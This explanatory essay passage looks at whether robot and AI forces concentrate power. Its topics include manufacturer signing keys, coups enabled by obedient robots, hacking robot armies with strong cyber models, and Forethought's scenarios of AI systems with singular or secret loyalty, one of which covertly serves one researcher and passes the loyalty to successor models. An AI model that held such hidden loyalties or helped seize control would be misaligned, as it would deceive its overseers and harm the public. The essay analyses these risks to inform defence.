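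If such a list was in the original software, the denial is wrong. An independent expert could test this by examining trains that neither SPS nor Dragon Sector had touched.

Newag reported the researchers to the authorities. It then sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, according to *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024). No court appears to have ruled yet on who wrote the locking code.

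### Why better security can strengthen the maker's hold

Suppose a hospital owns 40 delivery robots that accept software from anyone. An intruder could load a harmful program onto them, but the hospital could also pay a local firm to repair or improve their software. The maker then adds a signature check, which stops both the intruder and the local firm from loading programs. If the maker later charges a monthly fee to let the robots use the lifts, the hospital must pay it, run the robots without the lifts or buy new robots.

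The signature check worked exactly as a security engineer would want. It reduced the number of parties who could change the robots from almost anyone to one, and the hospital was not the one. The outcome depends on whose keys the robot trusts:

| Whose software will the robot run? | Can an intruder change it? | Can the owner or an independent repairer change it? | Can the maker change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
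| Anyone's | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only software signed by the maker | Only with a stolen key or another flaw | No | Yes |
| Software signed by the maker or the owner | Only with either party's key or another flaw | Yes | Yes |
| Only software signed by the owner | Only with the owner's key or another flaw | Yes | Only if the owner agrees |

UniPwn lets a stranger get root access to a Unitree robot, but owners could also use it to get root access to their own robots. When Unitree fixes a flaw like this, its customers become safer from strangers but also more dependent on the company.

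Newag's proposals for protecting Polish trains would have a similar effect. In March 2023 it recommended that the authorities require railways to check their trains' control software and restore it where necessary. It also wanted them to seal the sockets that technicians use for servicing. Newag says that any train with altered software should leave service until the holder of the software licence has checked it. These measures would make the trains harder to hack, but they would also give the licence holder a say in whether a railway that used a rival workshop could run its trains.

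### Should the maker or the owner have the last word?

The first argument for leaving control with the maker is safety. An owner who edits the program that balances a humanoid may make it fall on somebody, and a workshop that alters a train's brake control endangers passengers who never agreed to the risk. Newag makes this argument about its trains, and the argument would be good even if the accusations against the company were true.

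Makers also have a fair reason to want to know which software a machine was running when it injured someone, because they may have to pay. Under a European directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, a maker can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if the product was still under its control, for instance through software updates. Remote locks also make stolen machines less valuable, as in the Melitopol theft.

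Cory Doctorow, a Canadian novelist and digital-rights campaigner, makes the best-known argument for giving the owner control. In his 2011 talk *The Coming War on General Purpose Computation*, he argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody disapproves of. A maker can only approximate this by adding software that detects forbidden programs and blocks them, even if the owner wants to run them. Since owners would remove such software if they could, the maker has to hide it from them or stop them from changing it. An intruder who takes over that software can then hide where the owner cannot look.

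Doctorow does not object to signatures themselves, and in a second talk in 2012 he distinguished two ways of using them. Owners who choose whose signatures their machine trusts can use a signature check to find out whether somebody has tampered with it. The same check, using the same mathematics, locks owners out if the maker chooses whose signatures to trust and the owners cannot change that choice.

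He applied the argument to the Melitopol machines in 2022. Deere already used software locks that kept farmers from completing some repairs without an authorised technician. He warned that whatever had stopped the looters could stop any farmer. Somebody who broke into Deere's systems could also stop the machines, and so could a government able to give Deere orders. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Deere over its repair restrictions in January 2025, and Deere denied breaking the law.

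A supplier can exploit a buyer's dependence by hinting that supplies may be interrupted. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that China could respond to an unwelcome policy by mentioning that its factories for cellular modules, which connect machines to mobile networks, had "hit a few problems". Such a threat may be more useful than remotely disabling a whole country's machines, which a maker could do only once before customers looked for another supplier.

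Doctorow's argument is strongest for machines that can hurt only their owners. A pedestrian has no say in whether the owner of a driverless car removes its speed limit, and would probably prefer that the owner couldn't. But safety does not require the maker to control everything. Limits built into the hardware protect bystanders no matter who wrote the software, and an owner can safely replace a robot's cleaning schedule without touching the program that keeps it upright. Many of the powers that makers keep, such as refusing a repaired part or ending a cloud service, do little or nothing to protect pedestrians.

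### Elon Musk and Tesla's "robot army"

If a manufacturer has final control over its robots, it matters who controls the manufacturer. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, raised this issue on a call with investors in October 2025. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, and Musk said he worried that he might build an enormous "robot army" and that shareholders might then remove him. He said he would not feel comfortable building it without a "strong influence" over it. "Army" was a figure of speech, as Tesla intends Optimus for factories and homes.

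Musk then had roughly 15% of Tesla's votes and wanted a share in the mid-twenties percent. He said this would give him influence while still letting shareholders dismiss him if he went insane. On 6 November 2025 shareholders approved, with more than 75% of the votes cast, a pay package that could raise his share to about 25% over ten years if Tesla meets targets that include delivering a million robots. The following month Delaware's Supreme Court restored his 2018 pay award, which also lets him increase his holding.

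With a quarter of the votes, Musk could win a shareholder vote even if most of the other voters opposed him. If the holders of 70% of the shares vote, a majority requires just over 35%. With 15%, Musk needs another 20 points from the remaining 55, or about 36% of everyone else's votes. With 25%, he needs only 10 points from the remaining 45, or about 22%, so his opponents would need about 78% of the other votes to beat him.

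Supporters of Musk's pay package thought Tesla's value depended on keeping him. His worry about being replaced also has some merit, since his successor would inherit the robots and might use them worse. Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted against the package because of its size, the dilution of other shareholders and the company's dependence on one person. The last objection matters most for robots. Owning shares does not give someone the signing key, but shareholders elect the board, which appoints the chief executive, who manages the people who hold the key. People who buy an Optimus get no vote in these decisions.

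### Anthropic and the US defence department

Suppliers can also restrict how governments use their products. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

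On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for kinds of surveillance that, he argued, AI had made possible and the law had not caught up with. He also argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The department replied that it had no interest in either use, that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and that it would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Its argument has a democratic basis, since voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, while neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's executives. The argument's weakness is that "any lawful purpose" gives little protection where the law is silent, and the government has a large say in what the law permits.

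On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of defence work. The same day, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic's refusal therefore mainly changed which model the military would use.

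When Anthropic sued in March, government lawyers warned that the company might remotely switch Claude off or alter its behaviour during a military operation if it believed the military had crossed one of its lines. Anthropic answered that it had no such access to the copies running on the military's classified systems. Engineers can check that claim, so it is easier to settle than the question of who ought to decide. If Anthropic is right, its power over a copy already in use is limited to what it trained the model to refuse. It would still decide what to put in the next version and whether to supply it.

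On 26 March a federal judge in California suspended the president's order and the department's designation, and found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under a different law while it considered the case. Together, the rulings left Anthropic excluded from defence contracts but able to work with other agencies. Both of these first rulings were provisional, and neither decided how far a supplier may limit what an army does with its AI.

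## Why would replacing soldiers and police with robots concentrate power?

A government that wants to use force needs soldiers and police to carry out its orders. This dependence limits governments in a more basic way than contract terms do, such as those Anthropic wrote to try to limit what an army could do with its AI. Several researchers argue that robots could end this dependence, and that power would then pass to whoever commands the robots.

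### The argument in five steps

1. A ruler who wants to use force on a large scale needs many people to do it.
2. Those people can refuse, work slowly, leak the plan or change sides.
3. This limits rulers. Some of their orders fail, and they never give others because they expect them to fail.
4. A robot that accepts every correctly authenticated order does none of these things. If robots replace enough of the people, the limit disappears, unless somebody builds another one into the robots or their command system.
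5. The power that thousands of people had because they could say no therefore moves to whoever commands the robots.

A planned coup is less likely to leak if fewer people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of giving it away, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that nobody talks is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36%. If only five people know because robots will do the rest, the chance is about 90%.

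The limit can also work when nobody refuses an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that a government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, or badly mistreat the part of the population they come from, because the forces may overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. States that needed workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers also had reasons to educate people and give them political rights. The paper uses governments that live on oil revenue as an example of how a state can become less responsive to its citizens as it needs them less.

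### Three versions of the argument

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group, or one person, could suddenly seize control of a state by relying on AI systems in place of human supporters. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and planning strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They argue that the army would not have to be fully automated, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

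Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that doesn't require anyone to plot a takeover. Governments automate their armies, police and offices to keep up with rivals and save money, and citizens gradually lose their leverage. In this scenario, power may not end up with any human commander. Officials might still sign the orders while relying on AI systems they no longer understand well enough to overrule.

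William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also writing in 2025, treat loyal automated armies as one of many problems that very fast technological progress could bring. They focus more on how long a regime backed by such armies could last. A dictator's human supporters may grow dissatisfied and abandon him, but a regime could store a copy of a loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with new copies.

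These versions call for different responses. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that countermeasures could make the risk of a coup very low if work on them starts early. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human influence. A rule that robots must never help overthrow a government would address a coup, but it would do little to stop a gradual loss of influence in which every purchase and dismissal is legal.

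### Singular loyalty and secret loyalty

An AI system has a singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or small group over the law and the institution it belongs to. Forethought gives the example of a country whose relations with a rival are getting worse. Military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers, and everyone is under pressure to deploy them quickly. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots will therefore carry out his illegal orders, including orders that help him seize power.

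Nobody has to be planning a coup when the robots are bought. The head of state has authority over the army, so his demand that the robots be loyal to him sounds reasonable. In ordinary use, they would behave much like robots loyal to the law. The difference would show only when he gave an order that a court or parliament had forbidden.

An AI system with a secret loyalty covertly serves someone other than the institution it appears to serve. In Forethought's main example, set in 2030, the US government puts all its most advanced AI development into one project led by the fictional Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has these systems make all future ones secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside testers don't detect it because no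 other organisation has AI as capable. The military then widely deploys drones, tanks and communication networks built on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Reeves could hide the loyalty because he was already working without human engineers. If he had needed 50 of them to plant it, any one of them could have told a journalist. The argument about soldiers also applies to AI laboratories.

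Secret loyalty of this kind is much more speculative than singular loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that developers could already train AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but that this deception was basic and easy to detect. Al Nahian and colleagues' backdoor for robot planners was harder to detect, but it did not serve anyone's interests over several years or pass itself on to later models. Methods for detecting such behaviour may also improve as fast as methods for hiding it.

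Singular loyalty, by contrast, needs no new technology. If engineers build good authentication and add nothing else, they get a robot that carries out every order from its authenticated commander, which is already close to singular loyalty.

### How often do soldiers refuse?

If soldiers almost always obeyed, replacing them with robots would change little. The most useful figures on disobedience come from Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which compares 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most aimed to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence. The paper counts a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, not when a few soldiers deserted.

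| | Mainly nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Share that succeeded | 53% | 26% |
| Share of successful campaigns in which security forces defected | about 52% | about 32% |
| Effect of defections on the ratio of successes to failures | multiplied by about 46 | multiplied by about 2, which could be chance |

The 46 multiplies the odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, rather than the probability. Suppose that, without defections, nonviolent campaigns have one success for every four failures, which is a 20% success rate if partial successes are left out. Multiplying that ratio by 46 gives 46 successes for every four failures, or 92%. The figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 94 campaigns. E-International Relations' review of the pair's later book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, reports a smaller effect, with defections raising the probability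 of success by 60%.

These numbers show that defections and successful protest go together, but not which causes which. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data do not record the order of events. Soldiers may bring down a government by defecting, or they may defect because they see it is about to fall. The list also leaves out movements that governments crushed at the start, which probably makes resistance look more successful than it is.

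Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defections by the security forces. In many of the European revolutions of 1989, for example, civilians and officials may have switched sides while the security forces stayed loyal. A government that automated only its army and police would still depend on its tax collectors, railway workers and judges until it automated their work too.

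Soldiers' refusal to attack played a large part in the fall of President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986. After the defence minister and a senior general broke with Marcos, huge crowds gathered around the camps where the two men had taken refuge. Marines sent against the camps did not fire on the crowds, and helicopter crews sent there landed and joined the rebels. Marcos fled within days.

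In other cases soldiers did fire. On 12 November 1991, Indonesian troops opened fire on a peaceful funeral procession in Dili, in occupied East Timor, and killed more than 200 people. A British filmmaker recorded the massacre, and the international outrage that followed strengthened the independence movement. The next year, the US Congress cut funding for training Indonesian soldiers, and East Timor became independent in 2002. Conscience did not stop the soldiers from firing. The pressure that later helped East Timor came largely from outside the army, and replacing soldiers with robots would not necessarily remove that kind of pressure.

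A single refusal may also achieve nothing. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities court-martialled him and sent other units, which killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. In Burma in 1988, soldiers shot large numbers of protesters, and the army stayed in power. Rulers often make obedience more likely by sending troops from another region or ethnic group, who have less in common with the crowd.

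History therefore supports a weaker claim than the one sometimes made. Soldiers can refuse orders, and their refusal occasionally brings down a government, but nobody can count on it. Still, a ruler who is unsure whether soldiers will obey has a reason not to give the order. Dependable robots would remove that reason.

### Coups as problems of coordination

The political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* uses interviews about coup attempts in Ghana and worldwide data to explain why soldiers who dislike a coup may still go along with it. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, he argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what the other officers are doing and so has to guess what that will be. In his view, this makes a coup different from a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the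 more popular side wins.

It is hard to tell during a coup whether it will succeed, and *#Reviewing Seizing Power* in The Strategy Bridge notes that guessing wrong can be fatal. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone in the army that almost everyone else has already accepted the new government. Many have done this by seizing the main radio station.

A small calculation shows how this works. Let *p* be an officer's estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds. Being on the winning side is worth +1 to the officer and being on the losing side is worth −1. Joining the coup is then worth 2*p* − 1 on average, and resisting it is worth 1 − 2*p*, so an officer who cares only about winning joins when *p* is above 50%. Now suppose the officer thinks the coup is wrong, and that joining it carries an extra cost *b*. The officer joins only if:

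*p* > ½ + *b*/4

If *b* is 1, the officer needs to be more than 75% sure that the coup will succeed. If *b* is 2 or more, the officer won't join at all.

A robot under the plotters' command takes part in a coup without estimating its chances of success. The plotters need no broadcast to persuade it, and it follows orders that a human's conscience might forbid. Robots can also affect whether the remaining humans join. If robot battalions already surround the parliament, officers who had put the coup's chances at 40% might now put them at 80%, and those who needed 75% would join without changing their minds about whether the coup was right. This is one reason automating a small part of an army could matter so much.

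Robots could also make some coups harder. A robot that takes orders only through the lawful chain of command would not act on a radio broadcast from coup plotters, so a few hundred soldiers could no longer win by appearing to have won already. This is a serious advantage, because soldiers who can refuse a president's orders can also overthrow the president. Lawfare reports Singh's finding that between 1950 and 2000 there was at least one coup attempt in 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 76% in North Africa and the Middle East, 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia.

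An obedient robot army would reduce the danger from rebellious officers but increase the danger from the person the robots obey. A country whose generals regularly depose elected governments might benefit overall. Established democracies have more to lose, because their soldiers rarely attempt coups. Forethought's explanation, much like the one Singh might give, is that these soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

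### How far have armies and police gone by late 2026?

No country is known to have a robot force that could hold a capital city without human soldiers. But research is extensive, some trials have taken place, and forces in Ukraine regularly use armed machines that are mostly under human control.

*From dance floor to war* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, draws on more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other records about military humanoids. Chinese military institutions are testing humanoids against battlefield requirements, trying to buy them and the technology to train them, and studying how the robots might work alongside troops. Reuters found no evidence that China had put an armed humanoid into an operational unit. The robots still use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

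In August 2025, researchers at China's National University of Defence Technology modelled an attack in which six robots and accompanying soldiers clear an occupied building room by room. They expected suitable equipment to be available within five to ten years. Their paper did not specify what weapons the robots would carry or how they would treat civilians. The month before, an article in the Chinese army's official newspaper had discussed letting a robot fire on a person once a human had verified the target.

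China has since unveiled a military humanoid robot. *Robot Soldiers In The Making?* (Sruti, 2026) reported on 3 December that it was designed for reconnaissance, combat engineering and hazardous jobs. The unveiling is good evidence of what the designers want, but it does little to show that the robot works in battle or that any unit has received it.

The US Army launched a competition in 2025 for humanoids that could eventually work beside soldiers. Up to ten finalists were due to test their machines with military experts in 2026. As much as $1.25 million was available for follow-on contracts, a very small sum for a weapons programme. Foundation, the American start-up that makes the Phantom humanoid, has reportedly won research contracts worth about $24 million from the US Army, Navy and Air Force. It also reportedly sent two Phantoms to Ukraine for trials in February 2026. These contracts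 and trials do not show that any army has adopted Phantom as a weapon.

Police and border forces mostly use robots for observation. Nottinghamshire police tested a Unitree Go2, and some American forces lease Spot. The US Department of Homeland Security said in 2022 that it was testing Ghost Robotics' four-legged robots for border patrols. In late 2025 the Chinese company UBTech reportedly won a 264 million yuan (about $37 million) contract to supply humanoids for border crossings near Vietnam, where they would guide travellers and help with patrols. The best-known lethal case is from Dallas in 2016, when police used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. An officer controlled that robot remotely, and it had virtually no AI.

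| | Armies | Police and border forces |
|---|---|---|
| Research and contracts | Chinese research on humanoids, Foundation's American contracts | UBTech's border contract |
| Trials | US Army competition, Phantoms in Ukraine | Go2 in Nottinghamshire, four-legged robots at the US border |
| Armed use | Drones and some ground robots in Ukraine, mostly under human control | Rare, as in Dallas |

The argument does not depend on humanoids. A Taiwanese researcher told Reuters that robots with wheels, tracks or four legs are usually cheaper than humanoids for simple reconnaissance or carrying supplies. But a ruler who wants to control a city has to search homes, guard offices and arrest people, and flying drones are bad at this. Progress on robots that can work indoors among people is therefore more relevant here than progress on drones that attack trenches.

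The number of people needed to run each machine matters just as much. A thousand drones with one pilot each still require a thousand people who can refuse, even if they are far from danger. If one person can supervise a hundred drones, the same force requires only ten people. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions using only ground robots and drones. People controlled those machines from a distance, so soldiers were still involved in the decision to attack even though they stayed out of the assault itself.

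### Objections to the argument

Robots do not loot, rape or take revenge for a dead friend, as human soldiers sometimes do. If most crimes by armies are like these, which commanders did not order and may even have forbidden, well-designed robots could save many lives. But robots would make it easier to carry out crimes that a commander does order, because nobody in the ranks could refuse. Robots could also record everything they do, although whoever controls them may be able to delete the recordings. Replacing soldiers therefore looks better the more an army's crimes come from badly disciplined troops rather than from their commanders.

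Another objection is that engineers could build robots to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend this themselves, and a robot that reliably refused would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But it is hard to decide what is unlawful. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the highest court may disagree about the law, and the robot has to act on one view or the other. It may also not know enough to judge, since an order to block the road to parliament could be meant to protect the members or to trap them.

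Armies also have a fair reason to hesitate over robots that can refuse orders. A wrongful refusal in war could get people killed, and an enemy would look for ways to trigger one. Military AI systems in use when Forethought published its paper simply followed instructions, and their human operators were responsible for obeying the law.

Even robots that reliably refuse abusive orders limit a commander's power only if the commander cannot remove their ability to refuse. A government may need years to turn an army of conscripts into one that will fire on crowds, but whoever holds the key that signs the robots' software could send every robot a version that never refuses. An order that bypasses the AI model would not trigger a refusal either. Dividing control over such keys and orders among several people is therefore at least as important as training the robots well.

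Robots also need technicians, electricity and spare parts, so a ruler would still depend on people. Today's humanoids run for a few hours on a battery and break down often enough that a strike by mechanics could eventually stop a robot army. But a strike might take too long to stop a coup. The attempted coup in the Soviet Union in August 1991 was over in three days, and robots with charged batteries and a store of spare parts might keep going that long without much help. The need for technicians is a better safeguard against a dictatorship that has to last for years.

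Technicians are also fewer than soldiers, which makes them easier to pay well, watch or threaten, and they do not have to see the people the robots are about to shoot. Forethought describes a more distant future in which robots would do the repairs too. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 once factories make them in large numbers.

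Finally, cheap drones might strengthen the people resisting a government. Small workshops in Ukraine have built effective weapons from commercial parts, and a drone is affordable even for a group that could never buy a tank. A government that fears such attacks may hesitate to provoke its population even if its own robots never disobey.

But a government can usually buy more drones than its opponents, and it can control imports, search workshops and jam radio links. An armed resistance could also lose the advantages of peaceful protest. In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, violent campaigns succeeded half as often as nonviolent ones, and violence can make soldiers and officials unite behind the government. Groups that want to seize power can also get the same drones. Cheap weapons may therefore make it harder to rule by force, but leave the government no more dependent on its citizens' consent.

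## Could someone seize power by hacking a robot force?

A robot force obeys whoever controls its command system, who may not be the person the army put in charge. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack is especially attractive to a country's enemies because it can give them control of the country's military power as well as disable it. An army that hacks 100 enemy robots may gain 100 robots, whereas bombing them would only destroy them. A president, a general or an engineer could use the same method against their own country.

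### The coup by hacking

Forethought describes how a president might seize power by hacking a robot force. In its scenario, a government takes charge of AI development, and only the president and a few senior officials keep access to the strongest hacking tools. Meanwhile, the army replaces soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president, he breaks into many military systems at once. He disables some, uses the rest to impose martial law, and disbands the legislature.

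To seize power, even a president would need to hack his own army if its robots refused illegal orders or acted only when several officers approved. Hacking could get him past these safeguards, which stop robots from being loyal to one leader.

The scenario depends on three conditions:

1. The army has widely deployed robots that can fight without human soldiers.
2. The attacker is much better at hacking than the people defending the robots.
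3. Many of the robots share the same flaws, so a few discoveries open most of the force.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that armies were already vulnerable to cyberattacks, but that their systems were not autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. That still seems right in late 2026, because no known robot force could hold a capital. However, a coup would need only part of an army to be automated.

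Outsiders can't easily judge the third condition, because armies do not publish their flaws. The best public evidence is old. In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office reported that testers using fairly simple tools had taken control of American weapon systems, mostly without being noticed. Weak passwords and unencrypted messages were part of the reason, as they were in many of the consumer robots that researchers have since broken into. This evidence suggests that military equipment can have basic flaws, but not that one flaw would give a hacker access to most of an army's robots.

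Forethought expects shared flaws to become more common if one company's AI gets much better than the rest at designing weapons. Armies might then use that AI to design most of their systems, and if the work is rushed, the AI might reuse the same software in many of them.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

The second condition has changed the most since 2025. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not plan to release it to the public. Within weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux, which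 many robots use, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes between finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at turning flaws into working attacks (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

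The improvement in finding flaws is less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on them. The developers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked software tool, had already searched it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

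The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, the model completed the whole attack in one simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it before. But Quinn reports in the trade press that AISI could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

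A military command network ought to be well defended, and none of the benchmarks that Epoch AI combined involved military robots. But Anthropic has released stronger models since the spring, so results from then may understate what an attacker could do now. The evidence supports taking the second condition seriously but does not show that anyone could break into a whole robot army.

### Who gets the strongest hacking models?

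A powerful hacking model helps an attacker much less if the defenders have it too. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and wanted defenders to repair their software before then.

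Restricting access to the model protects the public, because criminals who got it on the same day as a hospital could attack before the hospital had repaired anything. It also gives the people with access an advantage, because they could look for flaws in other people's systems while those outside can't search their own as well. Just Security raises the concern that schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford the best defences may have to move to services run by a few large companies, which would then be responsible for much more of the world's security.

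R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* objects that such restrictions shut out defenders who were not selected for access, but do not stop attackers from getting capable models. The claim about attackers is only partly right. Some small, freely available models can apparently recognise several of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, but Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in turning flaws into attacks.

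Anthropic, a private company, made these choices about access. The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* describes its restrictions as responsible, but points out that no agreed rules or democratic body governed them.

Governments can overrule the company. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model for general use. The government had apparently learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company called the order a misunderstanding and said the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. By October it was offering Mythos 5.1 to approved security professionals.

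Other countries could do nothing about the order. The Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* treats it as proof that a foreign government can withdraw access on a whim. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may turn to Chinese AI instead. A country that defends its robot army with an American model would have to consider what happens if it loses access during a dispute with Washington.

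For a coup, however, unequal access within a country matters most. Forethought thinks that a head of state could demand unrestricted access on national-security grounds, and that a chief executive could just take it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, so a few people could gain power before outsiders know what the systems can do. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find flaws for several weeks before announcing the model. During that time it reported flaws so that developers could repair them, but a company with worse intentions could have kept them for itself.

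### Why seizing a force is harder than sabotaging it

To seize control of a country by hacking its robots, an attacker would first have to break into a large part of the force at nearly the same time. Suppose an army has 10,000 robots and an intruder can take over 500 an hour. If commanders notice after an hour and shut down the network, the intruder has 500 robots and the army has 9,500. A competent attacker would therefore hide a program on as many robots as possible and activate it everywhere at once. Even then, the attack would miss robots that were switched off or under repair.

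The attacker also has to keep control after the robots start to act. By then everyone knows about the attack, and commanders can jam the robots' radio links, refuse to recharge them or reinstall their software. The attacker would need to block new software, as an intruder using UniPwn could, and would probably need to capture some charging stations.

The hijacked robots must also be able to carry out useful orders. A robot built to haul ammunition, for example, can't arrest a minister. If the attacker can only steer robots one at a time, he needs about as many pilots as robots. If he controls the army's planning system, one person might order a whole group to close a road, though someone would still have to tell the robots whom to let through.

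Finally, the loyal part of the force must fail to respond. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that 10% of a military's AI systems could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He meant systems with secret loyalties, but the arithmetic is the same for hacked ones. An attacker with 1,000 of the 10,000 robots is outnumbered nine to one. If the attack also disables 8,500 of the others, the attacker outnumbers the remaining 500 loyal robots two to one. A rule that robots should stop when they receive conflicting orders may prevent accidents, but here it would help the attacker.

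Sabotage requires much less than a seizure, because a saboteur who wants to stop the robots needs to reach them only once and never has to give them a useful order. As a rough illustration, suppose an attacker has an independent 30% chance of meeting each of the four requirements for a seizure. The seizure would then succeed about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴), while sabotage that has to meet only the first requirement would succeed 30% of the time. The real gap would probably be smaller, because an attacker skilled enough to meet one requirement is more likely to meet the others.

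Sabotage can be enough for some purposes. A foreign army about to invade does not need to command the defenders' robots if they all stop working. Domestic plotters could also disable the robots that protect the government and then send in their own troops. The forum post on Mythos argues that such models reduce the number of people needed to cause disruption at a decisive moment. That seems right, but somebody would still have to take power afterward, and a small group of hackers may have no troops.

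Forethought describes another kind of hacking that needs no robots. If most officers consult the same AI adviser, plotters could hack it and use it to tell them all at once that the coup has the army's support. If coups depend on what officers expect other officers to do, as Singh argues, this might work as well as seizing the radio station once did. It may also be possible sooner than a robot coup, because armies can adopt AI advisers long before they replace their soldiers.

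### Outside attackers and insiders

An insider with valid credentials can skip much of the hacking. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention both cyberattacks and instructions planted by insiders as ways to take over an automated army. The insider might be an officer, a technician at the robots' manufacturer or someone with access to a signing key.

| Requirement | Needed for sabotage? | Outside attacker | Insider with credentials |
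|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching many robots at once | Yes | Must find flaws or steal a key | May already have access |
| Keeping control | No | Must stop the army from cutting the connection | Must stop colleagues from cancelling the credentials |
| Giving useful orders | No | Must learn how the command system works | May use it every day |
| Keeping loyal units from responding | No | Must disable or deceive them | May be able to order them to stay in barracks |

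Outsiders do have some advantages. A foreign intelligence service can try for years, and its hackers are unlikely to be arrested. There are also many more potential attackers outside an army than inside it. But a foreign government that seized an army's robots would still have to get the country's officials and citizens to obey it. A general or a president already has some authority, so people may go along with their takeover, especially if they do not realise it involved hacking.

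An insider with exclusive access to a strong hacking model, such as the president in Forethought's scenario, has both sets of advantages. Security staff would find the president especially hard to stop because he can dismiss them.

### Isolated networks, varied equipment and early repairs

An army can keep its command network off the internet, which would block many of the cloud attacks that worked on vacuum cleaners. But isolated machines still need updates and spare parts. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, reached Iranian nuclear centrifuges that were not connected to the internet, probably on a USB stick, and damaged them. It had to work mostly without instructions from its creators. That is acceptable for sabotage but a serious problem for someone who wants to direct robots through a changing crisis, so isolation protects better against seizure than against sabotage.

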